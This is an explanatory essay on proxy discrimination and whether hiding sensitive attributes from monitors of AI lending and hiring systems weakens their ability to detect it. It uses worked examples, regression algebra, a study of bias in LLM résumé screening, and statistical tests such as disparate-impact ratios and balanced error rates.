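# Does hiding sensitive attributes from AI monitors stop them from detecting discrimination by proxy?

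## What is hidden, from whom, and what the monitor is looking for

Discrimination by proxy happens when a decision about a person depends on race, sex, religion or another sensitive attribute through other information that reveals it. A lender that never asks about race can still treat applicants differently by race if it considers their postcodes and the city is segregated. One version, which is much older than AI, is what Americans call redlining, the practice of denying or limiting financial services to whole neighbourhoods, generally because the residents are poor or are people of colour. Machine learning makes the problem harder to spot because a model trained on hundreds of features can combine many of them into a proxy for the sensitive attribute without anyone having planned it.

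The usual precaution against discrimination is to delete the sensitive attribute from the data. Organisations often delete it both from what the decision-making system receives and from what its overseer receives. The second deletion raises the question of whether an overseer who does not know anyone's race can still find out that a system is treating people differently because of it. No published experiment appears to have tested this directly, by having one monitor judge the same systems with and without the attribute. The evidence comes from related work in statistics, law and the supervision of lenders, and from experiments on language models.

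The policy is the AI system or model that makes the decisions. The monitor checks those decisions, and can be a human auditor, a statistical test, or a second AI model that reads the policy's output. A sensitive attribute is a fact about a person that the decision should not depend on, and it becomes a "protected" attribute when a law designates it as one. Redaction means removing or masking that attribute, and sometimes its obvious stand-ins, in the input to the policy or monitor.

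### Three places to hide an attribute

The most familiar approach is to remove sensitive attributes from the policy's own input, on the theory that a model cannot misuse a field it does not have. US lending algorithms typically exclude race and gender to comply with fair lending law, as Bartlett, Nyarko and Goel note in *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination* (2025), but they can still favour certain groups. Computer scientists call this idea fairness through unawareness. Under the standard definition, given in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), an algorithm is fair so long as it does not explicitly use protected attributes in its decisions. Any model that lacks those attributes meets this definition, whatever it has learned from the other fields.

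When a sensitive attribute is hidden, the other fields usually still contain a good deal of information about it. A proxy is a feature, or a combination of features, that carries this information. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples: a first name on a résumé can reveal gender by itself, and a browsing history can reveal it through many small signs together. When the same attribute is present in many other parts of the data, so that deleting one copy leaves the rest, the data hold a redundant encoding of it. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gives an example from Facebook. Deleting a man's answers about his sex and whom he is interested in almost surely does not hide that he is gay, because an earlier study had managed to predict this from the sexual preferences of his male friends. A redundant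 encoding can do harm even if nobody recognises it. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) rejected fairness through unawareness, the approach of ignoring sensitive attributes, because of such encodings, and few researchers defend it now.

Redacting the monitor's input serves different purposes from redacting the policy's. A reviewer who reads past loan files does not decide who gets a loan, so hiding race from the reviewer does nothing directly to stop the policy from discriminating. It may protect applicants' privacy or keep the reviewer's own prejudices from affecting the verdict. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) describes an arrangement in US lending in which the policy and the monitor have different inputs. Credit card and car loan companies may not ask applicants their race, yet they must show that they do not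 discriminate by race. Regulators have therefore imputed race, which means estimating it from surnames and addresses. They may use these estimates to test a lender's decisions, but the lender may not use them to decide who gets a loan.

Even a monitor with full access cannot see a sensitive attribute that was never recorded. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (Fabris, Esuli and colleagues, 2021) lists the reasons companies lack this data: some laws forbid collecting it, privacy standards favour collecting as little as possible, and firms fear bad press. According to *The Privacy-Bias Trade-Off* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2023), 21 of 25 US federal agencies also reported substantial problems with data when an executive order told them to assess the equity of their programmes. A UK government report, *Enabling responsible access to demographic data to make AI systems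 fairer*, likewise describes organisations struggling to obtain the data that many bias checks require. Missing data is much harder to fix than redaction, because the organisation has no hidden column to restore.

Arguments that make sense for one of these places are often misapplied to another. Data minimisation, the principle that an organisation should hold no more personal data than it needs, is a sound reason to limit what is recorded. But *AI vs privacy*, an article from the IAPP, a trade body for privacy professionals, describes clients who applied it so strictly that they could not tell whether their model worked, let alone whether it was biased. A lender can make the opposite mistake by telling an auditor that its model never received race. That is true of the policy's input but does not show whether its decisions discriminate. *The Input Fallacy* (Gillis, 2022) calls it a "false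 hope" that excluding inputs can make a lending algorithm non-discriminatory, and proposes that regulators test outcomes instead. Comparing outcomes between groups requires knowing or estimating who is in each group, so a monitor testing a blinded policy this way needs that information.

Redundant encoding lets policies rebuild a hidden attribute from other information, so blinding the policy is a weak safeguard. This doesn't show that blinding the monitor impairs detection. It could even be argued that blinding the monitor does little harm, since the traces that reveal the attribute to the policy may also be available to the monitor. Much of the disagreement about redaction is over whether monitors can use those traces in practice.

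The field's terms add to the confusion, because "fairness under unawareness" has two meanings and a search for one also turns up the other. Chen et al. and Fabris et al. use the phrase for the situation in which an assessor lacks the sensitive attribute. *Counterfactual Fair Opportunity* (2023) uses it for the rule about what a policy may receive, and *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) puts it at the head of a passage that defines fairness *through* unawareness.

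Lenders seem less confused, at least about procedure. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors in US finance for *The Fair Lending Model*. Firms check a model's inputs for protected traits and for features that correlate highly with them; one regulator described green, yellow and red lists of variables. For the riskiest models, such as those that approve or price loans, firms then run a separate test of whether the results disadvantage some groups more than others.

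### A lending agent that never sees the group

Suppose an AI lending agent judges 1,000 equally creditworthy applicants, 500 from group A and 500 from group B. The agent sees where applicants live but never learns their group. The town has two postcodes, 0 and 1, and 80% of group B lives in postcode 1, compared with 20% of group A. Nothing else in the files distinguishes the groups. The agent approves 80% of applicants from postcode 0 and 40% from postcode 1.

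| | Group A approved | Group B approved | Both groups approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode 0 | 320 of 400 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 400 of 500 (80%) |
| Postcode 1 | 40 of 100 (40%) | 160 of 400 (40%) | 200 of 500 (40%) |
| Whole town | 360 of 500 (72%) | 240 of 500 (48%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) |

Within each postcode, the agent approves both groups at the same rate, but across the town it approves 72% of group A and 48% of group B, a gap of 24 percentage points.

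Postcode is a fairly strong but imperfect proxy here. Someone who guessed "B" for every resident of postcode 1 and "A" for everyone else would be right for 800 out of 1,000 people. Ceccon and colleagues measure proxy strength similarly, by training a classifier to predict the sensitive attribute from the remaining features. They score it by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 means the features reveal nothing about the group, and 1 means they reveal it completely. Postcode in this town scores 0.8.

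### Correlation, use and intent

Whether the agent is guilty of proxy discrimination depends on how the term is defined, and people define it differently. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) collects and analyzes the definitions in use. The claim that postcode is a proxy for race in lending is about where people live, and it would stay true even if every lender ignored addresses. The claim that a credit model uses postcode as a proxy for race is instead about how the model works.

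Tschantz calls the statistical link "capacity", meaning how accurately the proxy can recreate the attribute. Capacity depends on the population, so a feature may have no correlation with race across a state but a strong one in its largest city. It also depends on which other features are available. For example, the language a family speaks at home reveals much more about immigration once one knows the country they live in. Because capacity can be measured in so many ways, almost any feature has a little capacity for something, and Tschantz worries that auditors could go "proxy fishing" and flag nearly every variable in a model. Capacity alone is therefore weak evidence of wrongdoing, but it is a reasonable place for a monitor to start looking.

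Use is a causal matter. The policy uses a proxy if changing the proxy changes the decision. To express this, Tschantz borrows the "do" notation of causal modelling, in which do(*P* = *p*) means setting a feature to some value by intervention, as opposed to picking out the people who already have that value. The distinction matters because people who already live in postcode 1 may differ from their neighbours in other ways, and a comparison between the two sets of residents would mix those differences in. For the lending agent,

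Pr(approve | do(postcode = 0)) = 0.8, and Pr(approve | do(postcode = 1)) = 0.4.

Changing only the postcode on an application halves its chance of approval. Changing the applicant's group but keeping the same postcode has no effect, so a monitor that ran only this second check would clear the agent.

Capacity and use together are not enough for misbehaviour. Tschantz's counterexample is a genetic test for the sickle-cell allele. The result correlates with race, and a model that predicts sickle cell anaemia uses it, but it would be odd to call this racial discrimination when the gene is so much more closely related to the disease than race is. To separate such cases from the lending agent's, the legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz, whose definition Tschantz discusses, look at *why* the proxy is useful. They count its use as discrimination when the usefulness comes from the link with the protected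 group. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) leaves the matter to judgement. Its formal definition includes a "normative judgment oracle", in effect a person or body that rules on whether each use of a proxy is appropriate. That seems more honest, because what counts as a good reason cannot be calculated from the data. Proxy-based misbehaviour, then, is a decision that depends on a sensitive attribute through proxies without a legitimate reason for relying on them. The lending case is simple by design, because everyone in town is equally creditworthy and so the agent cannot justify using postcodes to predict who will repay.

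Some people use "discrimination by proxy" only for deliberate acts. According to *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024), older American usage referred to human decision-makers who chose a proxy because of its association with a protected group, and worry about unintended cases grew as algorithms spread. Tschantz finds that most authors now think intent makes the offence worse but don't require it, though the law can give it more weight. Intent is also the hardest of these things to infer from decisions. A lender who picked postcodes to keep group B out would produce the table above, and so would a lender who trained a model on old files with no intention of excluding anyone.

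### A gap is something else again

A disparity is a difference in outcomes between groups, whatever brought it about. The version that Chen and colleagues define, demographic disparity, is a plain subtraction:

δ = Pr(approve | group A) − Pr(approve | group B) = 0.72 − 0.48 = 0.24.

Tschantz calls this the bottom line impact and keeps it separate from capacity, use and intent, because a gap can exist without misbehaviour. Suppose that, in some other town, members of one group default more often. As Hardt and colleagues point out, a predictor that foresaw every default perfectly would then approve the groups at different rates, and it is hard to call such a predictor discriminatory when it only reports what will in fact happen. (One may still object to the conditions that made the default rates differ, but that is a complaint about more than the predictor.)

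*Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (2018) shows that a model can contain proxies even when groups have equal average outcomes. Dwork and colleagues imagine a more malicious case, in which a vendor selects a fair-looking number of people from a protected group but deliberately picks the wrong ones, to build up a bad track record for the group.

In the lending example, the misbehaviour causes the gap. If the agent ignored postcodes and approved 60% of applicants everywhere, it would make just as many loans and the 24-point gap would disappear. A monitor has to establish this causal link as well as find the gap.

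### What three monitors see

Give three monitors the agent's decisions on all 1,000 applications, and tell each of them that the applicants are equally creditworthy.

The monitor that has both groups and postcodes has the whole table. It can detect the 24-point gap and find that it disappears within each postcode, which suggests that the gap arises through postcode. It has no information about what the lender intended.

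A monitor that cannot see the groups has only the right-hand column, which shows 400 approvals out of 500 in one postcode and 200 out of 500 in the other. Since the applicants are equally creditworthy, that difference is already suspicious, and a diligent monitor would ask the lender to explain it. But the column would look the same in a town where both groups were spread evenly over the two postcodes, and there the gap in approval rates between the groups would be zero. The monitor therefore cannot tell from these figures alone whether approval rates differ between the groups.

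The record available to the monitor with neither groups nor postcodes shows only that the agent approved 600 of 1,000 people who were equally good risks. That is enough to show that the decisions were arbitrary, but a lottery would have produced the same record.

Each monitor can use evidence beyond the log. It might look up who lives in each postcode, send the agent invented applications, or read the reasoning that the agent writes out before it decides. Each of these methods could make up for some of what redaction removed, but each can also mislead the monitor in its own way. A monitor needs to know whether groups A and B fare differently and by how much, whether the agent's decisions depend on postcode, whether that dependence produces the gap, whether there is a legitimate reason for it, and whether anyone intended it. Which of these facts about this agent can each monitor establish?

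## How a policy rebuilds an attribute it was never given

Ordinary training on old loan files can produce the lending agent's postcode rule without anyone writing it. Suppose the bank's human officers once decided 1,500 applications. The applicants were all equally creditworthy and lived in the two postcodes in the same proportions as before. The officers ignored postcodes but were prejudiced against group B. They approved 700 of the 750 applicants from group A and 200 of the 750 from group B. The bank then deletes the group column and trains a model on the remaining fields to predict which applications the officers approved.

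Training repeatedly adjusts the model to reduce its errors on the old files, and postcode helps reduce them. The officers approved 600 of 750 applications from postcode 0, where most applicants belonged to group A, and 300 of 750 from postcode 1. With no other information, the model does best by predicting an 80% chance of approval in postcode 0 and 40% in postcode 1, which are the lending agent's approval rates. The model now counts postcode 1 against an applicant, even though the officers never considered postcode and the model never received the applicant's group.

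*Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015) explained to the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law that a computer treats its training examples as correct, so it cannot detect that an employer marked down disabled workers who performed as well as everyone else. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes a British medical school that used its past admissions decisions to build a program for sorting applications in the 1980s. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, apparently because the earlier selectors had.

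Even without prejudice in the record, postcode would help to predict defaults if group B really did default more often, perhaps because its members had smaller savings that the files don't mention. Removing the obvious proxy doesn't help much either. Prince and Schwarcz, in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020), argue that an AI without access to the most intuitive proxies finds less intuitive ones. Without postcodes, the branch where someone applied or the shops on their bank statement might serve as weaker proxies.

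A proxy does the most damage when using it helps the model fit its training data. Ceccon and colleagues tested this by deliberately relabelling some of the disadvantaged group's successes as failures in the training data and making proxies stronger or weaker, for example by adding a noisy copy of the sensitive attribute. They then tested the models on uncorrupted data. Proxies combined with biased labels could be far more harmful than a shortage of training examples from the disadvantaged group, even though the shortage had received more of the blame.

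### Where the idea comes from

Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008), in *Discrimination-aware data mining*, gave an early formal account of the problem. They studied classification rules, such as "refuse applicants from postcode 1", and showed that removing every discriminatory attribute is not enough to prevent discrimination when other background knowledge is available. Their main formal result uses that knowledge to connect apparently safe rules with discriminatory ones. In a follow-up, *Data mining for discrimination discovery* (2010), they gave census data as an example of such background knowledge.

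In the lending town, the agent refuses 300 of the 500 applicants in postcode 1. That figure isn't broken down by group, but a census table would show that only 100 of the 500 applicants belong to group A. Even if the agent refused all 100, the other 200 refusals must have gone to the 400 applicants in group B, so it refused at least half of them.

Dwork and colleagues listed "discrimination based on redundant encoding" among the evils they wanted to prevent. They defined it as replacing an explicit test for group membership with one that is, in practice, essentially equivalent, and called redlining a well-known form of it. They also discussed letting internet users choose which attributes advertisers may consider, and warned that redundant encodings could undermine that choice without the user, the advertising network or the advertiser knowing.

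*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) presented the idea to lawyers. In a passage quoted by Zuiderveen Borgesius, it describes redundant encodings as cases where group membership "happens to be encoded in other data" because some of the data correlate highly with it. The same year, Hardt and colleagues used the term for any way of predicting protected attributes from other features, citing the 2008 paper by Pedreschi and his co-authors.

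The definition of a proxy has loosened from a near-perfect substitute for the sensitive attribute to anything that helps in guessing it. The looser definition seems more useful. In the lending town, guessing a person's group from their postcode is wrong one time in five, but it is still accurate enough to produce a 24-point gap. A monitor that searched only for near-perfect substitutes would miss postcode as a proxy.

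### How weak cues add up

Most features reveal less about a person's group than postcode does in this town, but enough of them together can reveal more.

Imagine two groups of equal size and 25 cues, such as a favourite shop or a type of phone. Each cue points to the right group 60% of the time, which is only slightly better than a coin toss. Suppose also that the cues are independent, in the sense that among members of the same group, a mistake by one cue says nothing about whether another is mistaken. If a model guesses whichever group most of the cues point to, its chance of being right is the chance that at least 13 of the 25 are:

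Pr(correct) = Σ (from *k* = 13 to 25) C(25, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(25−*k*) ≈ 0.85,

where C(25, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* cues are right. With 101 such cues the figure is about 98%. On average, 15 of the 25 cues are right, and chance moves that number by two or three in a typical case, which is often too little to overturn the majority. As the number of cues grows, the average lead grows in proportion, while the chance variation grows only with the square root.

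A trained model can do better than a simple vote when cues differ in strength, by learning to give the stronger ones more weight. For independent cues and equal groups, the best weight is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the cue's accuracy. The postcode, at 80% accuracy, would get between three and four times the weight of each of the 60% cues.

The vote's accuracy depends on the cues making independent errors. If all 25 cues were copies of one another, the vote would be right 60% of the time, the same as a single cue. If they came in five bundles of five identical cues, it would be right 68% of the time, the same as a vote of five independent cues. If the errors of any two cues have a correlation of ρ, a tally of *n* cues is about as steady as a tally of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. When ρ is 0.2, this effective number of cues never exceeds five, however many the model has.

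Real features such as income, address, schooling and shopping habits are often correlated. Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues (2023), in *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings*, point out that the leading textbook's account of redundant encodings assumes independent features, and that hardly anyone had checked it on realistic data. They trained models to predict race and ethnicity from the health records of about 5.2 million US patients. Once a model had patients' names and addresses, adding more than 1,000 other features, including diagnoses, allergies, vital signs and insurance plans, improved its predictions only slightly, and they remained very noisy.

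This is good evidence against the idea that a big enough dataset always reveals race. It is weaker evidence that redaction works, because the comparison measures what health data add to names and addresses. A policy without names and addresses might learn more from the health data. Other kinds of medical data reveal more. Cheng and colleagues cite work in which models predicted patients' self-reported race from X-ray images with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99. In another study, models distinguished Black from White patients by their clinical notes with an AUC of up to 0.83. More than 40 physicians could not identify race from the same notes, so a human monitor reading them would probably miss the cues too.

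Cheng and colleagues also describe a trade-off that applies to redacted monitoring. The easier race is to infer, the more easily a policy can discriminate by it, but the more easily an auditor can also estimate it and measure the disparity. The physicians' case is an exception because the policy's model could find a pattern that the people checking it could not.

### What deletion does to the weights

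Deleting an attribute can make a model rely more heavily on its proxies. The omitted-variable formula from regression analysis shows why. Let *y* be the outcome that the model predicts, *x* a feature and *s* the sensitive attribute, with *s* = 1 for group B and 0 for group A. A linear model that has both *x* and *s* fits

*y* = β₀ + β₁*x* + β₂*s* + *e*,

where *e* is the remaining error. Since *x* and *s* are correlated, one can also predict *s* from *x*:

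*s* = γ₀ + γ*x* + *u*.

Now delete *s* from the data. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

*y* = (β₀ + β₂γ₀) + (β₁ + β₂γ)*x* + (β₂*u* + *e*).

The weight on *x* has changed from β₁ to β₁ + β₂γ. The extra term is the attribute's effect, β₂, multiplied by how well *x* tracks the attribute, γ.

The officers ignored postcode, so β₁ is zero in their files. β₂ is 200/750 − 700/750, or about −0.67. Moving from postcode 0 to postcode 1 raises the share of applicants in group B from 20% to 80%, so γ is 0.6. Deleting the group attribute therefore changes postcode's weight from zero to −0.67 × 0.6 = −0.4, which is the difference between the agent's approval rates of 80% in postcode 0 and 40% in postcode 1.

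Deleting the attribute narrows the approval gap between the groups from 67 percentage points under the officers to 24 under the agent. It also shifts harm to group A applicants in postcode 1, whose approval rate falls from 93% to 40%. The rate for group B applicants in postcode 0 rises from 27% to 80%.

The better the remaining data identify the group, the more of the old gap survives. When the feature *x* has no effect of its own, the share that survives equals the share of the variance in *s* that *x* explains. For postcode, this is 0.6² = 0.36. The same calculation works for the votes of weak cues above if we treat the result of each vote as a single feature.

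| What the model has | How often it identifies the group | Gap in predicted approval |
|---|---|---|
| One 60% cue | 60% | 3 points |
| Postcode | 80% | 24 points |
| Vote of 25 independent 60% cues | 85% | 32 points |
| Vote of 101 independent 60% cues | 98% | 61 points |
| The group itself | 100% | 67 points |

These figures assume that the lender approves people in proportion to their predicted chances, but many lenders would use a cutoff instead. A lender that used only postcode and approved everyone with a predicted chance above one half would accept everyone in postcode 0 and nobody in postcode 1. It would approve 80% of group A and 20% of group B, a gap of 60 points.

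A feature that is perfectly relevant can also pick up extra weight. Gradient Institute's *Ignorance isn’t bliss* describes a hiring model with two inputs, experience and gender, where experience partly depends on gender for social reasons. To put invented numbers on it, suppose that each year of experience raises the chance of being hired by 2 points, that past managers hired women 20 points less often than equally experienced men, and that the share of women among applicants falls by 5 points with each year of experience. Once the gender column is gone, a year of experience is worth 2 + (−20 × −0.05) = 3 points. The extra point is the managers' prejudice, and a reviewer who looked at the model would see only a sensible preference for experience. (If the managers had favoured women by 20 points, deletion would instead have cut the weight to 1.)

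The formula is exact only for linear regression. A neural network has no single weight for postcode, but its training also rewards using postcode in place of the missing attribute. *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (2025) records a common complaint that deleting the attribute may also make predictions worse for everybody.

### Anonymised résumés in Singapore

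An employer can ask a large language model to screen résumés without training it on any hiring records. The model will still have learned associations between hobbies and groups from its general training. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can recover ethnicity and gender from anonymised résumés, and whether their hiring judgements differ between groups.

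The researchers collected 100 Singaporean job descriptions, leaving out any that required a particular language or ethnicity, and had a language model write one nameless résumé for each. They then made 40 versions of every résumé by adding a short section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested the candidate's ethnicity and gender. There were five versions for each of eight groups: Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian men and women. One version for a Chinese man listed Mandarin, a robotics club, volunteer electronics repair and building PCs. One for a Malay woman listed Malay, traditional dance, teaching dance to children and performing at weddings. Including the 100 originals, which lacked this section, there were 4,100 résumés. All 41 résumés for a job had the same qualifications.

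Models recovered both attributes easily. The researchers scored them by F1, which combines the share of a group's members that a model finds with how often it is right when it names that group, and equals 1 for perfect performance. Across the models tested this way, scores ranged from 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and from 0.911 to 0.980 for gender. The researchers then removed one type of marker at a time, starting with hobbies and ending with languages. The scores for Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, were as follows:

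| Markers on the résumé | Ethnicity F1 | Gender F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Languages | 0.97–0.99 | 0.47 |
| Languages, activities | 0.97–0.99 | 0.77 |
| Languages, activities, volunteering | 0.97–0.99 | 0.86 |
| All four | 0.97 | 0.98 |

A model appears to infer gender by combining weak cues, with each type of marker adding some accuracy. One strong cue is enough for it to infer ethnicity. But the experiment always removed languages last, so it doesn't show how well a model would infer ethnicity if only the languages were removed. It could presumably still make a good guess from details like volunteering at a mosque or playing in an Indian orchestra.

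All 18 models in the study also judged the candidates in two ways. In direct comparisons, a model chose between a marked résumé and the unmarked original for the same job, or declared a tie. The average difference in win rate between a model's most and least favoured groups was 6.5 percentage points. Models also scored each résumé from 1 to 100, and the researchers calculated the share of jobs in which each group reached the top score. The average difference in that share was 6.3 percentage points.

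Chinese men ranked first most often, and the Indian and Malay groups tended to rank last. Different models agreed fairly well on this order. Gender mattered less. Its effect was clearest in the scoring, where men ranked above women within all four ethnic groups.

The gaps between groups are better evidence of bias than the second measure Tan and colleagues report, which is the distance from an ideal where the added section makes no difference. The second measure looks much more alarming, since groups reached the top score in only about 30% of jobs on average, against an ideal of 100%. But a model can miss this ideal without treating the groups differently, just by giving slightly different scores to different hobbies. In the direct comparisons, résumés for every ethnic group also beat the unmarked résumé more often than not, presumably because models give higher scores to résumés with more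 on them.

Asking models for reasons did not reduce the average gap, which rose to 7.2 points in both set-ups when the researchers told them to write two or three sentences of explanation before deciding. That rise is too small and uneven to show that explanations make bias worse. In the direct comparisons, the gap shrank for nine models and grew for the other nine.

Despite the paper's title, the markers were not subtle. The researchers chose them from common stereotypes. When 32 working professionals in Singapore judged résumés with all the markers showing, they never mistook one ethnicity for another, and said they could not tell in only 6 of 160 judgements. They declined to guess gender more than a fifth of the time, but their guesses were mostly right. Real applicants may leave such things out, or have hobbies that fit no stereotype. Tan and colleagues therefore present the results as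 a test of how vulnerable models are to conspicuous cues, not as an estimate of how much discrimination takes place. The recovery scores also don't prove that a model inferred a candidate's ethnicity while judging them. In Tschantz's terms, the scores establish capacity, and the gaps in outcomes establish that the markers affect decisions. A model might have reacted to Mandarin directly, without first guessing that the candidate was Chinese.

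Still, the groups fared differently even though these résumés had no names. Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with US résumés in *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*. College type still affected some models' scores after names no longer did.

### When the proxy is also relevant

A defender of the models could reply that membership in a robotics club is informative about a candidate as well as about gender. Barocas and Selbst give a real example of this difficulty. Evolv, a company that predicted which employees would quit, found that the distance between home and work was one of its best predictors. It dropped the feature because American cities are segregated, so distance could correlate with race. Other companies kept using it, and it isn't obvious that they were wrong to. Barocas (2019) writes in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* that there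 is no obvious way to determine how strong a correlation with a protected attribute must be before it should worry us, or how relevant a feature must be to justify using it anyway.

Tan and colleagues accept that activities and hobbies may signal useful skills. They split the jobs into those that men mostly do, those that women mostly do and neutral ones, and find that the models rank ethnic groups in broadly the same order for each. If job fit explained everything, one would expect the order to change with the type of job. It does change somewhat when the groups are also divided by gender. 15 of the 18 models put Chinese men first for the neutral jobs, but only 4 did so for the jobs that women mostly do. Job fit, or a stereotype about it, may therefore explain part of the results.

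For the other check, they cut the added section down to the languages line and reran the direct comparisons on four models. The Mandarin version won most often on all four. The gap between the best and worst language was 13 points for GPT-5 mini but less than 1 point for Mistral Small. This is the stronger check because it removes the robotics club. Even so, about three quarters of Singapore's population is Chinese, and a waiter or customer service manager who speaks Mandarin may be more useful there even if the advertisement doesn't ask for it. The objection therefore still holds for jobs like those, though it is much less convincing for a process engineer.

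With real hiring records, the omitted-variable formula would allow a more precise answer. β₁ measures what a feature predicts among people of the same group, and β₂γ measures what it adds by standing in for the group. In the hiring example, 2 of the 3 points for a year of experience come from experience itself, while postcode in the officers' files predicts nothing among people of the same group. The split cannot settle every dispute, because a feature may predict well within groups for reasons that are themselves unfair. But it would separate what robotics club membership predicts in itself from what it predicts because most members are boys. Estimating either β₂ or γ requires records that include the group.

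## Tests for proxy use when the attribute is available

An auditor who knows each applicant's group can compare approval rates between groups, measure how well the application files predict group membership, and look for a step in the lending agent's calculation that correlates with group membership and affects decisions. All three tests need the attribute, but they use it at different points, and a policy that passes one can fail another.

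### Comparing approval rates

The simplest test needs only the decisions and the groups. Subtracting one approval rate from the other gives the 24-point gap. Dividing them gives

ratio = Pr(approve | group B) / Pr(approve | group A) = 0.48 / 0.72 ≈ 0.67.

US employment regulators use the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 between two groups' selection rates suggests that the process harms the group selected less often. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) turned the rule into a formal definition, and lenders use similar ratios. However, Black and colleagues found that financial firms differ in how they define disparate impact and in how large it must be before they investigate.

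The two measures can give very different impressions when approvals are rare. A lender that approves 2% of group A and 1% of group B has a gap of one percentage point but a ratio of 0.5.

An auditor also has to consider chance. The usual statistic is

z = (s_A − s_B) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B)],

where s_A and s_B are the approval rates, n_A and n_B are the numbers of applicants, and p is the overall approval rate. Values above 1.96 are conventionally significant. The agent scores 7.7. If the auditor had only 25 applicants from each group, with the same approval rates, the score would be 1.7, and luck would remain a plausible explanation.

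A fairer comparison is often between people with the same qualifications, *q*:

δ(q) = Pr(approve | A, q) − Pr(approve | B, q).

Everyone in the lending town is equally creditworthy, so this adjustment leaves the 24-point gap unchanged. In another town, the table's two columns could be high and low income instead of the two postcodes, with the same numbers in every cell. The gap would vanish among people with the same income, and the lender would have a good defence if income predicted repayment. In the lending town, the agent's gap vanishes in the same way among people with the same postcode, even though postcode doesn't predict repayment there.

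An auditor cannot distinguish these towns by arithmetic alone and has to decide what counts as a qualification before running the test, preferably using evidence about repayment. A lender who could choose the qualifications afterwards could explain away almost any gap.

### Predicting the group from the files

Feldman and colleagues wanted a test that would work even if a company kept its algorithm secret. Their auditor trains a classifier to predict the protected attribute from the other features. If even the best classifier predicts it badly, no algorithm that uses only those features can treat the groups very differently.

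They score the classifier by its balanced error rate, which gives both groups equal weight:

BER = ½ [Pr(guess B | A) + Pr(guess A | B)].

The balanced error rate (BER) is 0.5 for a coin toss and 0 for a perfect classifier. In the lending town, guessing a person's group from their postcode is wrong for 20% of each group, so the BER is 0.2.

To connect this to the four-fifths rule, imagine guessing the group from the decisions alone, with "A" for everyone the lender approves and "B" for everyone it refuses. This guess has a BER of ½[1 + Pr(approve | B) − Pr(approve | A)]. Write β for the approval rate of group B. If the ratio is exactly 0.8, group A's approval rate is β/0.8, and the BER works out at

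½ − β/8.

A lower ratio gives a lower BER. So if no classifier using the files can achieve a BER as low as ½ − β/8, no lender that uses those files and approves a share β of group B can violate the four-fifths rule. The auditor can then certify the data.

The agent approves 48% of group B, which puts the threshold at 0.44. Predicting group from postcode gives a BER of 0.2, far below the threshold, so the auditor cannot certify these files. Predicting group from the agent's decisions gives a BER of 0.38, but this adds no information beyond the approval rates. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) gives an exact formula for converting this BER into the ratio of approval rates, ratio = β/(1 − 2·BER + β), which here is 0.48/0.72 again.

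Failing the test doesn't prove that the lender used a proxy. If the agent ignored postcodes and approved 60% of applicants everywhere, the files would reveal the group just as well, and the auditor still couldn't certify them. The test measures what Tschantz calls capacity, which is what a lender could do with the data. The auditor needs the attribute to train the classifier to predict it, but doesn't need the agent's code, and needs the agent's decisions only for β.

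Feldman and colleagues tried the test on firefighters' promotion exams, German credit records and US census data, including versions they had altered to hide the protected attribute. None of the data sets that passed showed disparate impact with any of the three types of classifier the researchers used to make decisions. However, a pass depends on the auditor's classifier, and a lender with a better one might find a pattern that the auditor missed.

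The balanced error rate (BER) is also a weak test when approval rates are low. If a lender approves 2% of group A and 1% of group B, group B is approved half as often, but guessing applicants' groups from the decisions has a BER of 0.495, barely better than a coin toss at 0.5. Feldman and colleagues warn that a company could exploit this by interviewing many people from a protected group and not hiring them.

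### The most revealing value of a feature

Firms also want to know which individual features to worry about. A correlation or an AUC describes a feature's average behaviour, and can miss one that reveals the group for only a few people. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a framework that looks for the most revealing value instead. It flags a feature *X* as a proxy for a group if, for some value or range of values *R*,

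Pr(group | X in R) ≥ T, where T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ).

Here π is the group's share of the population, and B is how many times more common the value must be inside the group than outside it. A fixed cutoff of 95% would be much harder to reach for small groups, because it corresponds to a B of 19 for a group that makes up half the population but about 614 for one that makes up 3%.

Postcode 1 is four times as common in group B as in group A. With the parameter B set at 3, T is 75%, and the test flags postcode because 80% of the applicants from postcode 1 belong to group B. With B set at 19, T is 95% and postcode passes. Sharma offers both settings as examples and leaves the choice to the firm, perhaps guided by features that reviewers already accept, such as credit scores. This gives the firm a lot of discretion, since a postcode that passes with B at 19 can produce a 24-point gap.

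On artificial data, the method found proxies that the usual measures missed. One feature indicated group membership only in a narrow band in the middle of its range. At the strongest setting, about 91% of people in that band belonged to the group, compared with 20% overall, but the feature's correlation with the group was 0.02 and its AUC was 0.52. On a standard US census data set, the test flagged "husband" and "wife" as proxies for sex, and birthplaces such as the Philippines, India and Vietnam as proxies for the Asian and Pacific Islander group. Mutual information, a common measure of average association, ranked "United States" above all of these countries as a proxy for that group, although only 1% of people with that value belonged to it.

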